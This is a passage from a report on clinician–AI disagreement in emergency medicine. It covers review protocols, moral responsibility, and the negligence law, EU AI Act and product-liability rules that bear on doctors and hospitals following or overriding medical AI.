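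*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues of 22 emergency department studies, in which sepsis alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This is an association across varied systems, but it is a good reason to keep the alerts on and be selective about which cases go to a reviewer. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes alerts that go to the patient's own team, with a plot of the patient's trend and the time within which staff should respond. The team could handle most of these itself and call the reviewer only when a dangerous decision was still in dispute.

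### What the reviewer should hear first

A reviewer who knows the AI's answer before she has thought about the patient may adopt it. In the hypothetical department, the AI was right in 100 of 150 disagreements and the clinician in the other 50. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's output is right 80% of the time, whether the AI or the clinician is correct. She would decide 120 of the 150 cases correctly.

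Now suppose she sees the AI's output first and, as a result, switches to its answer in half the cases where she would have disagreed. Her correct decisions rise from 80 to 90 where the AI is right but fall from 40 to 20 where it is wrong, so her total drops from 120 to 110.

With these numbers, seeing the AI's output first helps only reviewers who would be right in fewer than two-thirds of disagreements on their own. A department with reviewers that weak would do better to follow the AI.

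The attending's opinion can influence her in the same way. If the call begins "The software says sepsis, but I'm sure it was a seizure", the reviewer hears two conclusions before any facts. The attending could instead give the patient's age, vital signs, examination findings and the neighbor's account, then describe the two possible plans without saying which is the software's. The reviewer then says which she prefers and why. This might add half a minute, which most time limits for stroke or sepsis allow.

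She does need to see the AI's output after that, including the data it used, so she can check whether it leaves out an important fact. If it lists a lactate result from last month, she should be able to see the date.

Hiding the output at first may take some technical work. When a remote radiologist opens a head scan, the software's mark may already be on the image, so the department would need a way to switch it off until she has looked. A reviewer called about a sepsis alert can probably guess from the call alone that the software recommends antibiotics. If she commits to a plan before she sees the score, she at least won't know how strong that recommendation is.

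## Moral responsibility when the decision turns out wrong

A reviewer who hears everything in the right order, or an attending who follows the protocol exactly, can still choose the wrong plan. If the patient dies, the family may want to know who decided, why, and whose fault it was, and the person who decided may not be the one at fault.

Someone is responsible for a decision if it was theirs to make. They are answerable for it if they owe someone an explanation of it, and they are to blame if they made it badly and have no good excuse. Suppose a drug saves eight patients in 100 and kills one. An attending who gives it to the patient it kills is responsible for the decision and has to explain it to the family, but she may have done nothing wrong. Someone who did not make the decision can also be to blame, such as a colleague who knew the patient had a recent bleed and did not mention it.

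The table applies these distinctions to the sample protocol.

| | Responsible for | Has to explain | To blame if, for example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attending | Her own decision and what she tells the reviewer | What happened at the bedside and why she preferred her plan | She dismissed an alert without looking at the patient |
| Reviewer | The choice, when the protocol gives it to her | Why she chose that plan | She approved a clot-dissolving drug without asking about bleeding |
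| Hospital | The protocol, the on-call list and the choice of software | Why the rule gave the decision to that person | Managers knew that calls went unanswered and did nothing |
| Developer | How the software works and what buyers learn about its limits | Why the software gave that output, as far as anyone can tell | It knew of a fault and told nobody |

### The prerogative to be wrong

Kempt and colleagues want the physician to have the last word over a diagnostic AI because only she can take responsibility for the result. When two colleagues disagree and one goes ahead, people usually hold that one responsible. Software can't bear this responsibility, since a wrong decision makes no difference to it. If the physician decides against the AI and is mistaken, that was her "prerogative to be wrong". She should be able to disagree without fearing blame merely for being wrong. Otherwise, she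 may stop suggesting rare diseases, where she is more likely to be mistaken.

An attending who has the authority to overrule the AI still needs reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, just as she would for dismissing a colleague's second opinion. Accepting full responsibility for the decision is not enough, because it doesn't show that she considered the evidence, and the patient will bear most of the consequences if she is wrong.

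Kempt and colleagues also suggest that a physician who makes a wrong diagnosis deserves less blame if she consulted an AI, or if the AI agreed with her. If physicians must also give reasons for disagreeing with the AI, agreeing becomes the safer choice for a tired attending, because she doesn't have to justify it and is partly excused if the diagnosis is wrong. Consulting an AI doesn't prove that she examined the patient and thought about the case, so any reduction in blame should depend on whether she did.

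### Two minutes to give a reason

Kempt and colleagues use the example of breast cancer diagnosis, which rarely has to happen within minutes. Whether their demand is fair in an emergency depends on what counts as a reason. In Henderson, Hart needed only a few seconds to say that the woman was on dialysis. But it would be unfair to expect an attending to work out how the software reached its answer, because she might not be able to do that even in two hours.

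She should also need a stronger reason to overrule a tool that is right more often. A sepsis alert that is usually false, like the one Wong and colleagues studied, is a weak reason to give antibiotics, so a reassuring examination and a more likely explanation should be enough to set it aside. If a bleed detector is right on 95% of the scans it flags, an attending needs stronger evidence to ignore it, such as a radiologist's reading.

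The demand for reasons is hardest on a doctor who feels sure that a patient is sicker than his score suggests but can't yet say why. The department could accept "he looks much worse than his numbers" at the time and ask for a fuller account after the shift. The doctor owes that account to the patient and to her colleagues, but they don't need it within two minutes. She should still write down the short version before she knows how the patient did, because people who know the outcome tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

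### When the nearest person takes the blame

Giving the physician the last word may also make her the easiest person to blame for failures she couldn't control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the human closest to it.

In one of her examples, the crew had about as much time to act as some emergency teams have. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the opposite of what a stalling aircraft needs. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back whenever a pilot made the right correction. Neither pilot could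 feel through the controls what the other was doing.

The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

She argues that the pilots shared control with the aircraft's designers and its software, but responsibility stayed with the pilots. She doesn't claim that the pilots flew well, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how often this happens. The comparison fits some hospital cases better than others, because an attending who can examine the patient and reject an alert has more control than a pilot with failed sensors and misleading alarms.

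Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. In an emergency department, a family asks the same night what happened, before anyone has examined the software. The staff can describe the events, but it is too early for them to say who was at fault.

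Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about medicine. They fear that a clinician who accepts or replaces an AI's recommendation will draw liability away from the people who designed the system, bought it and approved its safety, as a heat sink draws heat away from a component. They compare the clinician to a Tesla driver, because in many collisions Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

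Clinicians may also blame themselves after an error, and some suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Learning from what went wrong can help them cope, but this is difficult if nobody understands why the AI gave its answer. Lawton and colleagues don't object to clinicians accepting liability for decisions they understand and control. An attending who examines the patient before rejecting a sepsis alert may well have that understanding and control, but a resident who carries out a default because nobody answers the phone doesn't.

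The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* argues that responsibility for harm from defective AI shouldn't fall squarely on the clinician. Pulse quotes its warning that clinicians could be "left in a bind", facing accusations whether they reject good advice or follow bad advice. The society represents doctors, so it has an interest in this debate. Its foundation also funded Shared CAIRE, a research project on how AI advice affects clinicians.

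### What clinicians and patient actors said

In the Shared CAIRE study, 21 clinicians from Britain's National Health Service held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance and made some conflict with clinical guidance (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*). Some consultations had no AI, for comparison.

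All 21 clinicians said they would be liable if the patient came to harm. One made an exception for an AI that dealt with the patient entirely by itself. But when the AI had already agreed on a treatment with the patient, every clinician who could have approved it asked to see the patient instead.

The actors completed a survey after each of 53 consultations. Overall, they held the clinician responsible most often, followed by the patient and then the AI. When the AI gave a recommendation with no supporting information, they held the clinician responsible in 91% of consultations, compared with 67% when there was no AI. When the AI also gave supporting information, they held the clinician responsible in 62% and the AI in 38%. With only about ten consultations of each type, these differences could easily be due to chance.

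Other clinicians read transcripts and said who would be responsible for any harm. They named the clinician in 30 of 67 answers and the hospital organization in four. Clinicians may therefore expect harsher judgment than their colleagues would give them. The questions also differed, since the researchers asked the 21 clinicians about liability and the others about responsibility. No group had to say who would deserve blame or owe the patient an explanation, and none of the consultations was an emergency.

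Some of the clinicians were uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI. One felt guilty, as if the disagreement had exposed a gap in their knowledge, but still believed the AI was wrong. Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians will protect themselves from liability by following advice they consider inferior. They want developers and others to share responsibility, without exempting clinicians.

### Somebody has to answer

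Sharing responsibility more widely can make it harder for patients to hold anyone to account. Elish draws on Helen Nissenbaum's term for this, the "problem of many hands", which arises when many people contribute to a system. The people who contributed to the Therac-25 ranged from programmers to executives. In an emergency department, the developer can point out that the hospital set the alert threshold, the hospital can point out that a doctor made the decision, and the doctor can point out that the software misled her. Even if all three are right, the family still won't know why the patient died.

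Compensation doesn't solve this problem. Sie argues in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* that patients have no claim for damages unless they can show somebody breached a duty. He proposes a program that would pay people injured by medical AI without requiring proof of fault. The money could support a family, but it wouldn't explain why their mother got no antibiotics.

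A hospital can avoid much of the conflict by explaining what happened separately from deciding who was at fault. It names one person who must answer the family's questions, and it assigns no blame until somebody has investigated. The person answering the questions needs access to the records and the authority to get answers from the reviewer and the developer. Otherwise, the hospital is likely to be sending a bedside doctor to take the family's anger on everyone else's behalf.

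Families also can't ask about an AI if they don't know it was used. In Shared CAIRE, the clinician did not mention the AI in 41 of 53 consultations, although the total seems to include some that had no AI. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure mostly to the clinician, partly because hearing about a disagreement might worry the patient, but they accept that in some critical situations the clinician should always tell the patient. A patient's death after a disagreement with the AI should be treated as one of those situations, and the clinician should tell the family.

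### The clinician followed the protocol and the patient died

Suppose the sepsis alert fires for the woman found on the kitchen floor. The attending suspects a seizure, and a nurse confirms the neighbor's account of the shaking. The protocol lets the attending follow her own plan without calling the reviewer, so she repeats the lactate test before giving antibiotics. The woman does have sepsis, and she dies.

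The attending owes the family an explanation that includes the software's sepsis alert and her reason for waiting. The hospital has to explain why its rule let her wait. A hospital that adopts this exception accepts 10 errors to avoid 40, based on the figures for the hypothetical department.

Kempt and colleagues' prerogative covers this attending, who had a good reason and was wrong. Elish's argument would also protect her from blame, but it focuses more on the hospital and the developer, who chose the threshold and the rule. The record doesn't show those choices, only an alert and a doctor who set it aside.

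### The clinician broke the protocol and the patient lived

Suppose an attending wants to give a clot-dissolving drug and the AI advises against it. She has time to call the reviewer but finds these calls irritating, so she gives the drug without calling, and the patient recovers.

By Kempt and colleagues' standard, the attending is at fault if she had no good reason to reject the AI's advice, whatever the outcome. Even if she had one, she also needs a reason for skipping the call. The liability-sink argument gives her little defense, because she had the information and the control. It does draw attention to how differently the hospital might treat her if the patient had died. If skipping the call causes harm in one case in 20, a department that punishes only the attending in that case is punishing bad luck, because the other 19 skipped the call too.

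The attending also owes the patient an explanation, because the patient bore the extra risk. The department should decide whether to disclose, because the attending would otherwise be deciding whether to reveal something that embarrasses her.

Breaking a protocol can also be right. Hart's refusal in Henderson was reasonable whatever happened to the woman later, because he had a good reason and gave it immediately.

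### The reviewer was wrong

In another case, the AI recommends the clot-dissolving drug and the attending objects. The patient had surgery the week before, but nobody mentions it on the call. The reviewer finds no important fact that the AI missed and chooses the drug, and the patient dies of a brain bleed.

Kempt et al. discuss one physician and one machine, but their reasoning about colleagues suggests that the reviewer is responsible because she settled the disagreement. Who is to blame depends on why she didn't know about the surgery. She may have failed to ask, the attending may have forgotten to mention it, or the hospital may have given her no access to the record.

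The family saw the attending give an injection that she had argued against, so she is the person most likely to be blamed for the reviewer's decision. She should tell the family what happened, but she can't explain the reviewer's reasons on the reviewer's behalf. The reviewer owes the family that explanation herself, by phone if necessary. If the reviewer works for an outside company, the hospital's contract with that company should require her to take part in these conversations.

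### No reviewer answered

The last case is the 3 a.m. dispute over stroke software, in which the operator paged a neurologist who had swapped out of the shift. This time neither the neurologist nor the backup responds. When the time limit runs out, the attending decides alone to withhold the drug. The patient never walks again, and a later review concludes that the drug would probably have helped.

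Kempt and colleagues would still hold the attending responsible because she made the decision. That seems right, but it leaves out the help that the hospital promised and didn't provide. The arguments of Elish and of Lawton and colleagues are strongest in a case like this. The cause is also most likely to stay hidden in such a case, because many people were involved. The neurologist may have reported the swap, a clerk may have missed the message, and a manager may never have tested the number. The backup may have been treating another patient or may have ignored the phone.

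Most importantly, a senior person from the hospital owes the patient an explanation of why nobody answered. The attending explains her own reasoning. If a resident had been alone and had followed the written default, whoever wrote the default would have to explain why they chose withholding the drug. The resident would still have to say whether she noticed anything that made the default dangerous for this patient.

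## Legal liability for following or overriding AI

The stroke patient who never walked again may want compensation. The usual claim against a doctor or hospital is for negligence, which means harming someone by taking less care than the law requires. The patient has to prove that the attending owed them a duty of care, that she fell below the standard expected of a doctor in her position, and that this caused their injury. Doctors clearly owe a duty to the patients they treat, so most disputes are about whether the doctor met the standard and whether her failure caused the injury.

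A wrong decision can still meet the standard of care. The attending was not negligent if a competent doctor with the same information and the same few minutes to decide could reasonably have withheld the drug, even if the drug would have helped.

The cause is often harder to prove than the mistake. Using the earlier figures for thrombolysis, suppose 50 of every 100 patients walk independently after the drug and 42 do without it. Of the 58 who go without the drug and can't walk, it would have helped 8, or 14%. Courts usually ask whether the right treatment would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so this patient needs evidence that their own chances were much better than average. (Some American states allow a claim for the lost chance itself.)

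A slow review is even harder to sue over, because the delay causes few of the bad outcomes that follow it. On the earlier estimate, a 15-minute delay reduces the number of patients who can walk afterward from about 50 in 100 to 49. Of the 51 who can't, 50 would have been unable to anyway. A department could harm several patients a year with slow reviews and never lose a case, so a lack of lawsuits is poor evidence that its protocol is safe.

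### The English test for negligence

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz examines how English law would treat a clinician who follows or rejects an AI's advice. Under the basic test, which comes from the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The patient in *Bolam* was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy when staff gave him no muscle relaxant and did not hold him down. Accepted practice varied at the time, and the court found no negligence.

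This test protects the attending in a faultless disagreement. If some responsible doctors would give the woman found on the kitchen floor antibiotics now, and others would repeat the lactate first, the attending can do either without being negligent, even if the AI advises the other.

In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that medical opinion supporting a doctor's conduct has to be logical and defensible. A nurse had twice called a senior doctor to a two-year-old who was struggling to breathe. The doctor didn't come, and the deputy she asked to go the second time never got the message because her pager's batteries were flat. No doctor had arrived when the child's heart stopped.

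The hospital accepted that a doctor should have come, but still won. The senior doctor said she would not have intubated the child even if she had been there, and the judges accepted expert evidence that this would have been reasonable. A court could reject the stroke patient's complaint about the unanswered phone for the same reason. That patient's hospital may be at fault for its on-call list but still owe nothing if the neurologist would reasonably have agreed with the attending.

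Judges also rely on clinical guidelines, such as those from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. Berz explains that a doctor who follows these guidelines has strong evidence that she acted reasonably, while one who departs from an established protocol needs to explain why.

### When an English doctor might have to follow the AI

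Berz concludes that English doctors have no general duty to follow AI at present. She thinks a court could fault a doctor for rejecting its advice only under these conditions:

1. The use is lawful and suitable. Regulators have approved the tool, and this patient is within its intended scope.
2. A body such as NICE has endorsed the tool, or doctors have come to accept it as part of ordinary practice.
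3. The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool gave this recommendation.

Even then, the doctor may reject the advice for a good clinical reason, such as a fact about the patient or a known weakness of the tool.

Average accuracy isn't on the list. Berz argues that a patient would have to show that the AI was better than this doctor in this case, and that patients will rarely manage it. The invented department from the earlier sections partly supports this argument, because the clinician was usually right when she knew something important that wasn't in the record, even though the AI was more accurate on average. But she was usually wrong in the other disagreements, and a rule that patients can hardly ever satisfy protects her whether or not she had such information.

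The third condition is the most doubtful. In the experiments on dermatologists and on biased recommendations, citations and visual explanations did not reliably help clinicians spot wrong advice. Doctors also act on blood tests without knowing the chemistry. Berz answers that a doctor who prescribes a drug can rely on a demanding approval process, but AI tools don't yet go through anything comparable. If they did, there would be less reason to insist that the doctor understand each recommendation.

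An English doctor can also be negligent for following the AI. Berz imagines a clinician who orders no further tests after a tool fails to flag a brain tumor. If NICE recommends the tool, relying on it is reasonable to begin with. That reliance becomes harder to defend if the tool wasn't designed for such a patient or validated in the patient's group, or if an examination contradicts its output. When the stakes are high and the doctor can't see why the tool gave its output, she may have a duty to investigate further. In an emergency, that duty can't require more checking than the patient has time for.

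Berz is even more wary of tools meant mainly to save time. A radiologist remains responsible for what queue-sorting software misses, even though they can't readily examine a scan that the software has put at the bottom of the list. A patient harmed by that delay might have a stronger claim against the hospital that chose the software than against the radiologist.

Her analysis covers software that finds patterns in data, not generative AI. A resident who asks a chatbot on her own phone about a patient would probably not meet the first two conditions, so a court would have little reason to blame her for ignoring the chatbot's answer. But if she followed a wrong answer, she might find it hard to defend herself.

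### Missing records

A patient usually can't find out what the software displayed or what the attending said to the reviewer unless somebody recorded it. English courts sometimes hold missing evidence against the party that should have collected it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not measured noise levels as the law required. The court therefore viewed the worker's evidence more favorably and the employer's with more suspicion.

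*Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* limits this principle. The court refused to draw the conclusion the patient's side wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep one. Berz expects judges to apply both cases to AI. If a hospital had a duty to keep the AI's output and a note of how staff weighed it, the lack of either may count against the hospital. The patient would still have to prove the claim, but with less evidence than usual.

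The sample protocol requires a written record that includes the times. Once a hospital adopts such a rule, a patient's lawyer can argue that the hospital recognized a duty to record the call time, so a missing time may matter in court when it might not have before. It is debatable whether an internal rule is enough to create that duty, but a department shouldn't require records that its staff won't have time to make.

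### Hospital policies in American courts

In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether a doctor was negligent, after hearing experts from both sides. The traditional standard is what other physicians customarily do, though in some states it is now what a reasonable physician would do (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Most claims settle, but both sides negotiate based on what they expect a jury would decide.

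A hospital's own written policy is usually admissible as evidence of the standard of care, but in most states breaking it doesn't prove negligence by itself. The leading case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. A college football player broke his leg, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a cast that cut off the circulation. Surgeons eventually had to amputate part of the leg. The court let the jury consider the hospital's bylaws, along with state regulations and accreditation standards.

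The jury could also hold the hospital itself negligent, partly because it had not required the doctor to consult a more expert colleague. A hospital that installs AI without a plan for disagreements could face a similar argument. Hospitals are also liable for the negligence of their employees. Many American emergency physicians work for outside companies, but courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor was on its staff.

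The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) adds duties that don't depend on negligence. Nearly every American emergency department has to screen anyone who comes in to see whether they have an emergency condition. If staff find one, they have to stabilize the patient or arrange a proper transfer. A triage score doesn't count as screening, so a department can't send a patient away because software ranked them as low risk.

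Under EMTALA, federal appeals courts generally ask whether the hospital screened the patient as it screens others with similar symptoms, not whether the screening led to the right diagnosis. The hospital's written procedures are therefore important evidence. If the protocol requires a call to the reviewer before a patient with chest pain goes home against the AI's advice, and staff skip the call for one patient, that patient might have a claim under EMTALA as well as for negligence. Courts tend to overlook minor departures from procedure, but a judge might not consider a skipped review minor.

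### Oversight and product liability in the European Union

Each EU country has its own negligence law, but two sets of EU rules affect the hospital and the developer. The first is the AI Act. According to Berz, medical software is "high-risk" under the Act if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and most diagnostic tools need such an assessment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, and disregard or override its recommendations. Article 26 requires deployers, in this case hospitals, to follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The Act also requires these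 people to have training, authority and support.

A protocol that names a decision holder and a reviewer would help a hospital show that it has done this. A standing order to follow the AI would be much harder to reconcile with Article 14, as would a default that carries out the AI's plan when nobody answers the phone. A default that a doctor has written for each treatment is safer, provided whoever is at the bedside can depart from it.

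Article 26 also requires hospitals to monitor the system and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. Patients have longer than that to sue, normally three years in England and often a similar period elsewhere in Europe. A hospital that deletes the logs after seven months may therefore comply with the Act but have no logs to show a court. Staff who identify a serious incident must immediately inform the developer and then the authorities, according to the text that Blue Note Logic reproduces.

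Most of these duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates apply to deployers as well as developers (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | February 2, 2025 (reworded in 2026) |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |
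| High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Annex III of the Act's original 2024 text lists systems for triaging emergency patients. A triage tool that is also a medical device might fall under either date, so a hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier one.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterward. A sepsis tool that a private hospital installs in 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if its design never changes significantly. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities and may affect public hospitals. The European Commission may also relax particular duties where product law already gives equal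 protection, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The second set of rules, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The patient has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely.

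One wrong output doesn't make software defective, because any sepsis tool will miss some patients. The directive would help more if the developer had released an update that stopped the tool from reading lactate results. It doesn't apply to the attending, who isn't a manufacturer, but it can apply to a hospital that substantially modifies an AI system, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act deployer complete operator guide* notes. Retraining a model on local patient data might count as a substantial modification, but choosing an alert threshold within the developer's allowed range probably wouldn't.

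### Doctors' decisions in front of mock jurors

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so researchers describe invented ones to volunteers. Tobia and colleagues did this in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to advise on chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

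Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German adults and German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judges appoint. The table sorts the average ratings by the treatment the doctor gave and whether the AI had recommended it.

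| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip on a 7-point scale.)

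Among American adults in 2020, the AI's agreement with the doctor raised ratings by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023 it raised them by 0.42 points, again for both doses. Tacconelli and colleagues present their 2023 results as a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but the effect is about a third as large. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the question's wording had also changed slightly, and nearly half of the American participants in the second study failed a check or didn't finish. In the first study, about a third failed the checks.

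The German physicians were more forgiving overall, but they seemed to disapprove of a doctor who gave the high dose against the AI's advice. Their view matters because a physician's expert opinion often decides such cases in Germany. In 2023, even the lowest American average was above the midpoint of 4, so overriding the AI did not come close to ruining the doctor's defense.

Participants in an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a brain bleed when AI had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which had more than 1,300 participants and two cases. In the brain bleed case, which involved a stroke patient, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with just over 56% when no AI was involved and half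 when the AI had missed it too.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI flagged a bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. Among participants told that the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient. Among those told that the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The study has since appeared in *Nature Health*, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

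The patient suffered the same injury from the same mistake in both versions. Participants may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had been more careful, or that one who had formed their own opinion had more right to disagree.

In all these experiments, overriding the AI was a mistake. The results therefore can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who rejected bad advice and then harmed the patient in some other way. Participants also read only a short summary and heard no opposing experts.

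In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided the fault in two scenarios among the victim, the organization that deployed an AI system, its user and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. When told that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear fault, they shifted much of that blame to the user and the victim. If jurors in a hospital case did the same, the attending physician could be held responsible for the AI's share of the fault as well as her own.

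### How much the bind should worry an attending

Emergency physicians noticed the problem before most of these experiments were done. ACEP Now (2022), a magazine for emergency physicians, points out that a doctor who trusts a computer's "normal" reading of an ECG gets little sympathy if the patient does badly. Overriding a reading of "acute STEMI" (a heart attack that needs an artery opened urgently) can be even harder to defend if the computer was right.

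The brain bleed figures roughly illustrate how this could distort a decision. Suppose a jury sides with the patient 75% of the time if the attending wrongly overrides the AI, and 50% of the time if she wrongly follows it. Let *p* be the probability that she is right when she and the AI disagree. Her risk of losing a case is 0.75 × (1 − *p*) if she overrides the AI and 0.5 × *p* if she follows it. These risks are equal when *p* is 60%.

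If both kinds of error do equal harm, the patient is better off with the attending's plan whenever *p* is above 50%. An attending who wanted only to avoid losing in court would therefore follow the AI against the patient's interests when *p* was between 50% and 60%. Above 60%, overriding the AI is better for both the patient and the attending. In the invented department, a clinician who knew something important that wasn't in the record was right 80% of the time, so she had no legal reason to follow the AI.

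This calculation applies answers about scans to other decisions, and it assumes that patients are equally likely to sue after either kind of error. It also assumes the attending knows *p*, but she can only guess it, and a frightened doctor may guess too low. If forming her own view first reduced the 75% to 53%, as it did for the radiologist, the threshold would fall from 60% to about 51% and the conflict would almost disappear.

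### Whether a protocol protects staff

A protocol could help the attending by producing that kind of evidence. The sample protocol requires her to record both plans and her reason, but not whether she formed her plan before seeing the AI's output. A line for this would take a few seconds to fill in. It wouldn't apply to a sepsis alert that reached her before she had met the patient, and staff should then leave it blank rather than invent an answer.

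The department's audits could also help. In Bernstein's experiment, half the participants sided with the patient when the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed. That share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Brown University quotes Bernstein as saying that people are more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it isn't perfect. An attending who withheld antibiotics despite an alert would want the jury to know that most flagged patients don't have sepsis, as Wong and colleagues found, but she can use her own hospital's figures only if it has collected them.

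In England, the protocol would also be some evidence that responsible doctors considered the approach acceptable. One department's protocol carries less weight than NICE guidance, especially if the people now defending it wrote it. A professional college could strengthen that evidence by publishing a model protocol.

But staff can fail to keep any promise in the protocol. The sample gives the attending two minutes to respond, and she may take five because she is intubating another patient. A reasonable doctor might well do the same, but the lawyer for the patient who waited can show the jury the written limit and her recorded time. If the department's records show that half of all responses are late, the lawyer also has a case against the hospital.

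A hospital could avoid this by replacing "within two minutes" with "promptly". That would make the protocol easier to defend but much less useful to a nurse who has stopped an order and is waiting for an answer. It would be better to keep the limit, staff the department so that people can usually meet it, and say in the protocol what happens when they can't. The sample protocol sends the nurse to the backup physician after two minutes, so an attending's late response triggers the next step instead of simply breaking the protocol.

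The protocol should also allow staff to depart from it for a clinical reason, which they record afterward. For example, an attending might skip the call to the reviewer because the patient's throat is closing. An attending who skips it out of irritation has no such reason to record, and is probably in a worse legal position than if the rule didn't exist.

Following the protocol isn't a complete defense either. Suppose Hart had given the fluids in Henderson and they had filled the woman's lungs. He could have said that the hospital's protocol and the charge nurse both required them. But he had seen the dialysis catheter and knew it meant the fluids could harm her, so a court could ask why a competent nurse would give them anyway. The hospital would have to defend a protocol that had no exception for dialysis patients.

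The same applies when the reviewer chooses the clot-dissolving drug over the attending's objection. The attending still has some responsibility, even though the protocol gave the choice to someone else. If she knows the patient had surgery last week, she has to say so. If the reviewer dismisses this, the attending should refuse to give the drug and go to the backup.

### The duty of a reviewer who never met the patient

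Doctors often ask colleagues for informal advice, and American courts have mostly been reluctant to hold the colleague liable. Many require a doctor-patient relationship, which a quick question in a corridor doesn't create. A reviewer under a protocol is less protected, because the hospital has assigned her to the case, she can look at the patient's record, and staff will act on what she says.

Minnesota's Supreme Court went further in *Warren v. Dinter* in 2019. A nurse practitioner at a clinic thought that a woman with abdominal pain, a fever and a high white blood cell count needed to go to the hospital. She phoned the hospital and reached Dr. Dinter, who was responsible for admissions. By her account, he said the patient didn't need to come in. The woman went home and died of sepsis three days later. Dinter had never met the patient, but the court ruled that he could owe her a duty of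 care because he could have foreseen that the nurse practitioner would rely on his decision, and it sent the case back for trial.

Courts in other states don't have to follow the Minnesota decision, but the facts of that case closely resemble a review. The caller disagreed with the doctor on the phone, who controlled what happened next. A reviewer whose decision is final under the protocol should assume that she owes the patient a duty of care, and her insurance should cover liability for breaching it. If she works in another state, she may also need a license in the patient's state.

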